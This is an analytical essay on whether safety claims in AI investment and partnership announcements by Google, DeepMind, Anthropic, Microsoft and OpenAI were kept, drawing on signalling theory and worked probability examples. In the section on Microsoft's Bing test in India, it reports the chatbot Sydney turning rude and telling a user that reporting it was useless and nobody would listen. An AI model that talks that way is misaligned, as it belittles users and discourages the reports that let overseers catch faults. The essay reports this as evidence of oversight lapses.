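# Safety Claims in AI Investment and Partnership Announcements, and What the Companies Did Next

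## How a safety claim in a deal announcement can be tested

Companies that build advanced AI systems need more money and computing power than most of them can raise alone, and they get much of it from larger technology companies. When two companies agree on an investment, acquisition, supply contract or partnership, they usually announce it in a press release, a blog post or sometimes a joint letter from their chief executives. These deal announcements give the commercial terms that the parties want known and include some quotations from their leaders. Many also contain safety claims, which are statements about how the parties handle, or will handle, risks from AI systems. Outsiders can compare these claims with what the companies do afterwards, as they release models, hire and lose staff, and publish or withhold test results.

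A few companies appear repeatedly. Google, part of Alphabet, sells advertising and cloud computing and has owned the London laboratory DeepMind since 2014. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and was the main early investor in OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Google and Amazon, the largest cloud provider, have both invested in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and that all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models.

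Investors read these announcements for the size of the deal and its risks. Customers want to know that the product won't embarrass them. Employees, some of whom joined an AI laboratory because the technology worried them, look for signs that the new money will change how the laboratory runs. Regulators read the announcements too, and in January 2024 the FTC sent orders to five companies involved in the three partnerships. Its report dealt with competition, including start-ups losing access to resources they need, so it posed little challenge to safety claims. A line about responsibility is easy to write and reassures all of these readers, which gives companies enough reason to include one whether or not they mean it.

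Some claims refer to a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the "if-then commitment" at the core of most frameworks. For example, if a model turns out to be able to help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the company adds security, restricts use and monitors it in real time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such policies. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies that had one by November 2025. The policies vary a good deal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the testing organisation METR, in which nine of 12 policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included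 conditions for halting development.

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities before its public release. The company's own staff do most of it, sometimes with outside firms or a government body. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) described a voluntary August 2024 agreement that lets the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the company's models before and after release. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

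### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker can make it or abandon it without penalty, so careful and careless companies can both make it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates when such statements are informative, using a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which initially thinks her ability is equally likely to be high or low. If a demanding job would suit Sally when her ability is high but make her miserable when it is low, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and should act as if she had not made it.

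Crawford and Sobel (1982) had already analyzed the cases between these extremes in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, the speaker knows some quantity exactly, but her interests differ somewhat from the listener's. She might, for example, want the listener to believe a figure a bit higher than the true one. In equilibrium she can convey only a rough range. The closer their interests, the more the listener can learn.

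Careful and careless AI companies would both like investors and regulators to think them careful, so either might claim to be careful when announcing a deal. But a specific claim risks putting off one audience or another, which a general expression of concern for safety does not. For example, a company that plans to ship a model every few months may hesitate to announce that it will hold each one back for half a year of testing, because customers might believe it and buy elsewhere.

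A costly signal is a statement or act that a company with no intention of behaving carefully would find too expensive to copy. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the theory and illustrates it with a numerical example. One group of workers produces 1 unit of value and another produces 2, but an employer cannot tell them apart. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

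A less productive worker ends up with 1 without the education and 2 − *y\** with it, so she skips it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2 with it, so she chooses it over the same 1 if *y\** is below 2. When *y\** is between 1 and 2, education sorts the workers perfectly, even though it does not improve their work in this example. If it cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer could not use education to tell them apart.

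A safety commitment is evidence that a company is careful if a careless company would find it harder to make. A rich company can put a large sum into a safety fund whether it is careful or not, so the size of the sum alone is not evidence. A promise to let outsiders test every model, and to hold back any that fails, is stronger evidence because it is a small burden for a company that would have done so anyway and a heavy one for a company racing to release.

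Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied this idea to AI in an October 2023 brief that included private companies among its cases. CSET uses a slightly different definition, in which a signal is costly if backing down would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially. It describes four ways a company can make a signal costly. The company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, spend money at the start on testing facilities, take on a continuing expense such as ongoing verification, or invest up front in something that may earn the money back, such as models that are easier to interpret. By this definition, even a press release can be costly if it is specific enough for others to notice when the company backs down. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the underlying problem "fakeability",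 meaning how easy it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for.

Most real statements fall somewhere between talk, where lying has no consequences for the speaker, and proof. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the ends of a continuum. Between them, speakers can lie but suffer some harm for it, such as a damaged reputation. Spence left reputation out of his model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one for honest signalling, but AI companies announce deals every year to much the same readers and could build one.

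A safety claim can also be tested against the law. Since January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the statute known as SB 53, has prohibited frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The statute exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Penalties run to $1 million per violation, which Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls a high ceiling. That is low relative to the deals, at one twenty-thousandth of the $20 billion in the three partnerships the FTC examined. But fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding of dishonesty would probably hurt a company more than the fine. *Trust but Verify* (Singer,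 Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to verify their claims, and reports that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

### How far a statement should move belief

How much a safety claim reveals about a company depends heavily on which other companies would have made the same claim. Suppose there are 200 companies, of which 100 will later behave carefully and 100 will not, so one picked at random has an even chance of being careful. The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.

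Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, and 90 of the careful ones and 80 of the careless ones include a warm statement about safety in their announcements. An outsider who reads that statement should raise the probability that the company is careful from 50% to 90/170, or 53%. If 60 of the careful companies and only 10 of the careless ones make a different statement, reading it should raise the probability from 50% to 60/70, or 86%. In general, the reader should multiply the starting odds that a company is careful by the ratio of the two rates, which is 9 to 8 for the first statement and 6 to 1 for the second.

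Leaving out a safety claim is also evidence about a company. When nearly every company includes the warm sentence, only 10 careful companies and 20 careless ones leave it out, so the probability that a silent company is careful falls from 50% to 33%. Omitting the sentence changes that probability much more than including it does. With the harder statement, 40 careful companies and 90 careless ones say nothing, so silence lowers the probability to 31%.

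The reader's starting estimate also matters. Someone who thinks only one company in five is careful would raise that estimate from 20% to 22% after reading the warm sentence, or to 60% after reading the harder one. Studies that score many companies against joint pledges come closest to supplying real rates, but they are limited by how checkable the pledges are. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) found that all but one of the commitments gave the public no way to check them.

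### Kinds of claim and verdicts

Safety claims differ in what they specify, which determines what an outsider can check later. A values statement describes beliefs or priorities and specifies no action, amount or date. A procedural promise specifies a step the company will take, such as a review before each release. A resource pledge specifies an amount of money, staff or computing power. A binding term is part of a contract, a regulator's condition or a governing document, and someone else can enforce it. The wordings in the table are invented.

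| Kind of claim | Invented example | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Values statement | "Both companies care deeply about safe AI." | Nothing in particular |
| Procedural promise | "An outside team will test each model before release." | The testers' report, and its date |
| Resource pledge | "We will spend $50 million on safety research by 2028." | Accounts, grants, staff numbers |
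| Binding term | "The investor may end the contract if the review does not take place." | The contract, and a party willing to use it |

A signed agreement can still be non-binding. The testing agreement that Anthropic described to Congress is between a company and a government, but it is voluntary, which makes it a procedural promise. Frameworks can also be worded softly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes several of the elements it lists as "intentions", including the internal and external oversight meant to ensure that a company carries out its policy. Enforcement also depends on where the promise appears. A promise to test each model is only a promise when it is made in a press release, but if a large developer puts it in its published framework, California can now fine the company for breaking it.

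Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim is *kept* if the company followed it for as long as it was in force, *weakened* if the company formally loosened or withdrew it, and *broken* if the company did not follow it while it was in force. A claim is *untestable* if it is too vague or too secret to check. This verdict reflects the wording or the available evidence and does not accuse the company of bad faith.

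Companies do revise their safety policies publicly, so the distinction between a weakened promise and a broken one matters. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework listed dangerous cyber capabilities as a category whose threshold was still to be set. Anterola and colleagues record that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without setting a threshold. If a deal announcement had promised that threshold, the promise would be rated "weakened". The California statute makes such changes easier to date because it requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework, and its reasons for the change, within 30 days.

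### A worked example from November 2023

On 8 November 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced that it was expanding its partnership with Anthropic. The opening paragraph describes Google as "committing to the highest standards of AI security and safety", and two of the release's three section headings concern safety or security.

The section on safety standards says that both companies had attended the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park the week before. It adds that both worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and with MLCommons, a non-profit group that produces data about AI systems. None of this commits either company to a step it had not already taken. The section on security, which reads much like an advertisement, says that Anthropic now uses three Google Cloud products that detect misconfigured systems, secure staff access from various devices and help respond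 to threats. These products are useful for protecting a company's computers and customers, but they have little to do with what a model might do once people are using it.

The executives' quotations come closest to safety claims. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that AI development "needs to be done in both a bold and responsible way". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "a shared commitment to develop AI responsibly". Both statements express values. The release mentions no safety test, review, sum of money or deadline, though its section on chips gives performance per dollar to one decimal place.

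The verdict is untestable because, under Kurian's phrase, a quick release would count as bold and a delayed one as responsible, so no release schedule could contradict him. Google Cloud wrote the text to sell cloud services, where a testing protocol would be out of place, so the lack of testing details is weak evidence about either company. The quotations are also weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 8 at best, because a cloud company is unlikely to call its partner timid or irresponsible.

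### What counts as conduct

No single number captures how carefully a company behaves. Several measures are available, and each has a hole in it.

The time between model releases is the easiest evidence to get, since release dates are public. A shorter gap after a promise of caution suggests that the company may not have kept its promise. But a model released quickly may still be well tested, and a delay may only mean that training went badly. Release dates are also ambiguous, because companies often give a model to selected customers before the general public and use it internally before either.

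How long testers had the model before release is a more direct check on a safety claim, but outsiders usually learn this only when a tester or an employee talks. It is also an imperfect measure, because automated tests can do in a day what once took weeks, and a long test with poor access may find less than a short one with full access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a test that finds no risk does not show that the risk is low, especially where the testers had limited access or resources.

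Safety staff and computing power show what a company was willing to spend on safety, but even a large team has no effect if the company ignores it. Companies seldom publish these figures, and they can define "safety" to include anything from research on deceptive models to filtering spam. A team can also grow while shrinking as a share of the company, so a single headcount is weak evidence of the company's commitment to safety.

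Departures attract the most attention, especially those of senior safety researchers. People also leave over pay, burnout, conflict with a manager or a better offer, and some turnover is normal in a field that hires this aggressively. A departure is stronger evidence when the person gives a reason related to the original claim, or when several people leave the same team within a few months. People who leave without giving a reason may have had the same one but signed an agreement not to discuss it.

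Published test results, which companies usually put in a "system card" or "model card" released with the model, are the most direct evidence. However, the company chooses most of what goes in, and Anterola and colleagues note that firms often rely on internal tests that third parties cannot easily verify. Publication has also lost some of its value as a signal. Companies in California could choose whether to publish until 2026, when the state began requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Because careful and careless companies must now both publish, by Spence's reasoning publication no longer distinguishes them, though the level of detail still can.

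Every measure could have an innocent explanation, so agreement between two or three is stronger evidence than a dramatic result on one. Rival explanations remain a serious problem even then, because there are so few companies to compare.

Conduct can test a claim only if it came after the statement. If a company that already tests its models announces that it tests them, the announcement describes the past and predicts nothing. The attendance at Bletchley Park mentioned in the Google Cloud release, for example, came a week too early to count. Earlier conduct is still useful as a baseline, because it shows whether a company that spent four months on testing before a deal still spends four months afterwards or has cut that to one. The test period ends when the company formally withdraws the claim. Later conduct cannot break the promise, though it may show why the company withdrew it.

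## Google's purchase of DeepMind and the promised ethics board, 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do any intellectual task a person can. Google bought the company in January 2014 and barely announced it. According to *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014), Google confirmed the purchase after the news site Re/code asked about it, but declined to give a price. Re/code reported $400 million, and later accounts range from about $500 million to more than $600 million.

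The public learned of the ethics board through a leak to the news site The Information, which reported that Google had agreed to create one as part of the deal. Other outlets repeated the claim and credited The Information, including The Christian Science Monitor in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Neither company announced the board or published its terms, so there is no official wording to quote. The public knows about the board only from reporters and from what people involved in the sale chose to tell them.

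### What the founders said about the board

Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, soon confirmed the plan. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported on a magazine profile in which he discussed it. In 2016, *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. Hassabis said their names would probably be made public "shortly" and that he was trying to convene a similar external board, shared by several computing companies. He also said DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments.

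DeepMind would not tell reporters who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met, and the members' names did not become public. In October 2017 Suleyman said that the board dealt with AGI, which Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* described as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. Given that focus, the board could have been inactive for years and still fulfilled its role.

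The most detailed account is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843 about who controlled the laboratory. In passages that 9to5Google reported, a person familiar with the deal said that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the acquisition. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

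If this account is right, the promise was a binding term, because DeepMind's side could in principle have enforced the contract. But the people best placed to enforce it now worked for Google, and nobody else could read it. To an outsider, it was at most a procedural promise that some board would review something.

Hassabis later told Time magazine that he had turned down a larger offer from Facebook, partly because Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines. ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* reports that Alan Eustace, a former Google senior vice president, described a similar understanding in the same article, so someone from Google's side has confirmed that ethics was part of the deal. Turning down more money is decent evidence that DeepMind's founders cared about the terms in 2014, but weak evidence about Google, which could agree to a secret board whether or not it meant to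 listen to one. Giving up control over AGI would have been a larger concession, though Google would have had to make it only if DeepMind succeeded in building it.

### How the separate laboratory disappeared

DeepMind did run one oversight body publicly. In February 2016, as Quartz notes, it set up a panel of nine independent experts to review its work with Britain's National Health Service. Their names were public and they published annual reports. The panel ended after DeepMind announced in November 2018 that its health team would move into Google. The panel was never part of the 2014 promise, but it is a useful precedent because a reorganisation ended the oversight by moving the unit under review.

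Google also tried an outside ethics council, which is easy to confuse with DeepMind's board. The council was to have eight members and meet four times in 2019. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that Google cancelled it after just over a week, amid controversy over several members. That controversy suggests one innocent reason to keep a board's membership private, although DeepMind had already kept its own board's members secret for five years.

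Meanwhile, DeepMind's managers were negotiating for more legal independence. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which draws on Parmy Olson's Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a commercial conflict in which Google covered the laboratory's large losses and wanted its researchers to earn some money. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, writes that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

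Neither company has explained how that board related to the one from 2014. Executives reviewing their own company's research are a much weaker check than an independent board with sole control of AGI. The talks also cast some doubt on the 2019 account of the contract. It is odd that the founders spent years asking for more control if they already had solid legal control of their most important technology. Perhaps the contract covered only AGI and they wanted protection for everything else, or perhaps it was weaker than Hodson's source believed.

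In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google wanted to "significantly accelerate" its progress and avoid falling behind in the AI race. In the announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also promised "bold and responsible" development, much the same pairing that Google Cloud used about Anthropic that November. The merger broke no published promise, but it made it very hard to say which technology was DeepMind's and which was Google's, and any agreement about "DeepMind's technology" depends on that distinction. Hassabis led the merged unit until August 2026, when, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he moved to chairman and also became Alphabet's chief scientist.

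Outsiders cannot test whether Google kept its 2014 promise. Some kind of board probably existed, since two founders discussed it on the record. But the companies never disclosed who sat on it, what it could block or whether it had to report to anyone, so no later event could show that Google had ignored it. Hassabis's prediction that the names would "probably" appear shortly was the only remark outsiders could check, and it proved wrong.

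### Weapons and the AI principles

The 2014 promise may not cover Google's later decisions about weapons, safety reports and testing, particularly if the board dealt only with AGI. But each decision can be judged against a commitment that Google published later.

In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and alignment with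 widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google weakened this commitment. It openly withdrew the principle on a known date, gave a reason, and replaced it with one that lets the company judge each use for itself. It is less clear whether the change also affected the 2014 deal. Hassabis has said that the terms of the sale ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. Removing the principle would not by itself have broken such a term, because it did not put the technology to military use. But the public principle was the only version of the restriction that outsiders could read, and Hassabis put his name to the post defending its removal.

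### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, saying the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares the release with three earlier pledges. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including the results of safety evaluations, for major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. It accepted a similar international code that October. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it agreed to explain how, if at all, outside parties such as governments are involved in assessing its models.

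Google's explanations for the missing documentation varied. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch there was no model card because the release was "experimental". A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

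Nolan's second article covers an open letter from 60 British lawmakers, which PauseAI published that August as *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They wanted it to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, publish reports on a set timeline and name the outside testers. Google replied, as TIME also reported, that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". But it confirmed to TIME that the institute had no access before release. Google's statement about the checks could therefore be true even if the institute first saw the model at its public release or later.

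Google's best defence is that the pledges set no deadline, so a late report might still satisfy them. Calling the model "experimental" is a poor defence, because anyone could use it for free and the White House pledge covered public releases. On a plain reading, Google broke that pledge for three weeks and then met it with a sparse report. This failure to publish does not show that Google skipped its internal tests. The company seems to have published faster afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out.

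### Whether Deep Think needed a new evaluation

Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model uses much more computing time before answering a question. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* noted that Google was still testing an earlier version of the mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, for safety before its full release.

The dispute began on 12 February 2026, when Google released an upgrade and reported in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which applied at the time, required a further risk assessment when a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google published no new safety results with the upgrade.

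Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about this, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and described it as the intelligence behind Deep Think's recent results, according to The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now lists the 84.6% score under the 3.1 name.

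The spokesperson's first answer was therefore misleading at best. It may not have been strictly false, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports Google's corrected position that the upgrade did not technically trigger the framework, but that the company had tested it anyway and would share the results. It calls both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

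The same article quotes a different view from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who responded when people still thought the upgrade used the old model. He argued that a model's abilities now depend on how much computing power a user applies to each question, and that anyone willing to use more could already exceed Deep Think's level. He therefore thought companies should test a model with a lot of computing power from the start, so that releasing a mode like Deep Think would change the risk little. The argument is sound, but it does not cover an upgrade to the underlying model.

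The results Google later published were mostly reassuring. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card reported a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode, in which the model reached none of Google's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. On a set of AI research tasks, its average score was 1.27 times the human baseline, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it crossed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, but Deep Think did worse than the ordinary mode in that area once Google accounted for the extra computing.

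There is no way to tell whether Google broke its framework's rule on testing. A jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is a material increase in performance by any ordinary meaning, so the rule required an assessment. But the rule set no deadline for publishing one, and the tests are undated in the card. If Google ran them before 12 February, it followed the rule while denying that the rule applied. Google's week of silence was a separate failing, and it may also have mattered legally because California's publication rule was by then in force.

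Two months later Google changed the rule. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a better-performing version needs a further assessment only if Google also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. In the previous version, that concern was the reason for reassessing. It is now a second condition, and Google decides whether a model meets it. The document's list of changes mentions only "more detail on our risk management process". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is more favorable, citing stronger security standards and a clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions. The procedure is easier to follow, but the promise to reassess is weaker because a large jump in performance no longer requires a full assessment by itself.

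## Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and the promise of shared safety values, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, added more in 2021 and announced a third, multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. Google owned DeepMind and could reorganise it, but Microsoft never bought OpenAI, which kept its own directors and staff. Microsoft and OpenAI could both release the same models to the public, so each had to rely on the other's caution. Unlike Google and DeepMind, they also published official statements about their deals, so outsiders can read what they claimed.

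### The announcements of 2019 and 2023

In their joint release of 22 July 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI quoted both chief executives on safety (Microsoft, 2019). Satya Nadella of Microsoft said the ambition was to democratize AI "while always keeping AI safety front and center". Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "crucial that AGI is deployed safely and securely". The companies also said that their planned computing platform would adhere to their "shared principles on ethics and trust", but they did not list those principles.

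These are all statements of values, and a careless company about to invest $1 billion in a partner would have said much the same. Nadella named nothing that Microsoft would do or refrain from doing, though his "always" sounds demanding. Altman was talking about AGI, so nothing OpenAI released over the next few years could contradict him.

In a separate post that day, OpenAI (2019) repeated the line about safe and secure deployment and made a remark about its business that is easier to check. The company needed a lot of money for computing power. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, wrote that the most obvious way to get it was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its technology, mainly through Microsoft. The company was telling readers that it would avoid some of the usual commercial pressure, though this wasn't a safety claim.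 In November 2022 it released a product, ChatGPT.

On 23 January 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it remained a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, and that it was governed by a non-profit. It said this structure let it raise money without giving up its belief in "the need to prioritize safety". It added that Microsoft shared its values, and that the two companies' teams "regularly collaborate to review and synthesize shared lessons" to improve their systems and future research.

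Microsoft discussed safety only in the last paragraph of its own post, where it described a "shared commitment" to trustworthy and safe AI. It cited OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and its own Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for product teams. The executives' quotations were vaguer than in 2019. Nadella spoke of advancing research "responsibly", and Altman said Microsoft "shares our values".

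Most of this is again a statement of values, with some exceptions. The sentence about the non-profit describes a binding term, because the non-profit's directors could enforce their view of safety by dismissing the chief executive. The sentence about joint reviews is a procedural promise, but OpenAI didn't say how often the teams met, who attended or what would happen if the reviews found problems. It also tied the lessons to "real-world use", which suggests that much of the learning would come after release. Microsoft's Standard is a real procedure, but Microsoft judges its own compliance.

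Neither the 2019 nor the 2023 announcements name a body that reviews models before release. Such a body may not have existed in 2019. By January 2023 the companies had at least the beginnings of one, and mentioning it would have been the strongest safety claim they could make.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The fullest descriptions of this body, the Deployment Safety Board, come from October 2023, when both companies sent the British government accounts of their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. Microsoft wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation". They had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go through a review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. The evidence could include adversarial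 testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the product that contained the model.

In its account for the summit, OpenAI (2023) described a more powerful board than Microsoft had. OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", which implies that the board could also refuse. Microsoft described only a review, which would not necessarily stop a company from releasing a model. The accounts therefore differ on the most important point, whether the board could block a release. In both accounts the board dealt with deployment, and OpenAI specified that the board had no say over which models to train.

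Neither description names the members, gives the number each company appointed or explains what happened if they disagreed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Microsoft's members could outvote OpenAI's, or whether everyone on the board was also responsible for shipping products.

Accounts differ on whether the safety board belonged to both companies or to OpenAI alone. Both companies called it joint in 2023, but AIChief's *Musk's lawsuit puts OpenAI's safety to the test*, a summary of court testimony from May 2026, describes it as OpenAI's own, and other coverage of the same trial refers to an "internal" safety board. The companies' written accounts deserve more weight because each company had reason to know and the accounts agree. The later descriptions are probably shorthand, though OpenAI may also have had a separate board of its own. The difference matters because Microsoft had accepted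 the board's authority and could break its rules if the board was joint, but may have had no obligation to it if it belonged to OpenAI alone. In that case, the question is why OpenAI could not control what Microsoft did with its models.

It is also unclear when the board was formed. Microsoft dated its processes to 2021, but a Microsoft spokesman later said that a "predecessor" had approved the company's first release based on GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, in early 2023. OpenAI wrote that the board itself reviewed GPT-4, and that this was the first eligible deployment. The same people may have done the work before the board got its name. Or the formal rules may have come later than 2021, in which case there was less to violate in 2022.

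### The Bing test in India

A Microsoft spokesperson said in February 2023 that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, under the codename Sydney and "based on earlier models". The test began well before GPT-4 existed, and the feature was a precursor of the chatbot Microsoft later added to its search engine, Bing.

In 2022 Microsoft also tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them. This account comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board.

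The complaints began no later than 23 November 2022. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that this was "a useless action" and that nobody would listen. The news site Semafor found another user on the forum who wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether this was "a Bing issue".

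Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the chatbot replies Gupta quoted were authentic, but they closely resemble those American users received three months later. Which model produced them is also unclear. Microsoft may have tried GPT-4 on some users of a chatbot that otherwise ran on older software. In that case, both its statement about "earlier models" and the New Yorker's account would be true. The complaints are therefore good evidence that Microsoft had a warning about its chatbot, but weaker evidence about GPT-4.

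The warning apparently did not reach Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services. In February 2023 he wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. That sounds more like carelessness than concealment, but finding such cases is the main safety benefit of a trial with real users.

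Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, revealed that the safety board had been bypassed in a New York Times article that June, which the NZ Herald republished. He said he had been told that the board learned of the tests only through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release. He also said the company's safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down. His knowledge of the India episode was second-hand, but he had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, which suggests he was sincere.

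Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam reports that this confirmation came after the New Yorker investigation appeared, but it is the only source for that timing. The false denial, even if it was a mistake, makes Microsoft's other assurances about testing harder to rely on.

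OpenAI's board of directors, which ran the non-profit and was separate from the safety board, also learned of the deployment late. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam's summary. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored". The summary also says that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time, which seems to conflict with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps some staff objected to a plan, and nobody told them or their superiors that Microsoft had gone ahead.

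The test took place more than three years after Nadella's promise, so it counts as later conduct. It fits badly with "always keeping AI safety front and center", especially if Microsoft ignored both OpenAI's advice and a review it had helped to design. But Microsoft could answer that a limited trial in one country is a sensible way to find faults, or that a trial isn't a "deployment". The 2019 release rules out neither answer, so Nadella's claim has to be judged untestable.

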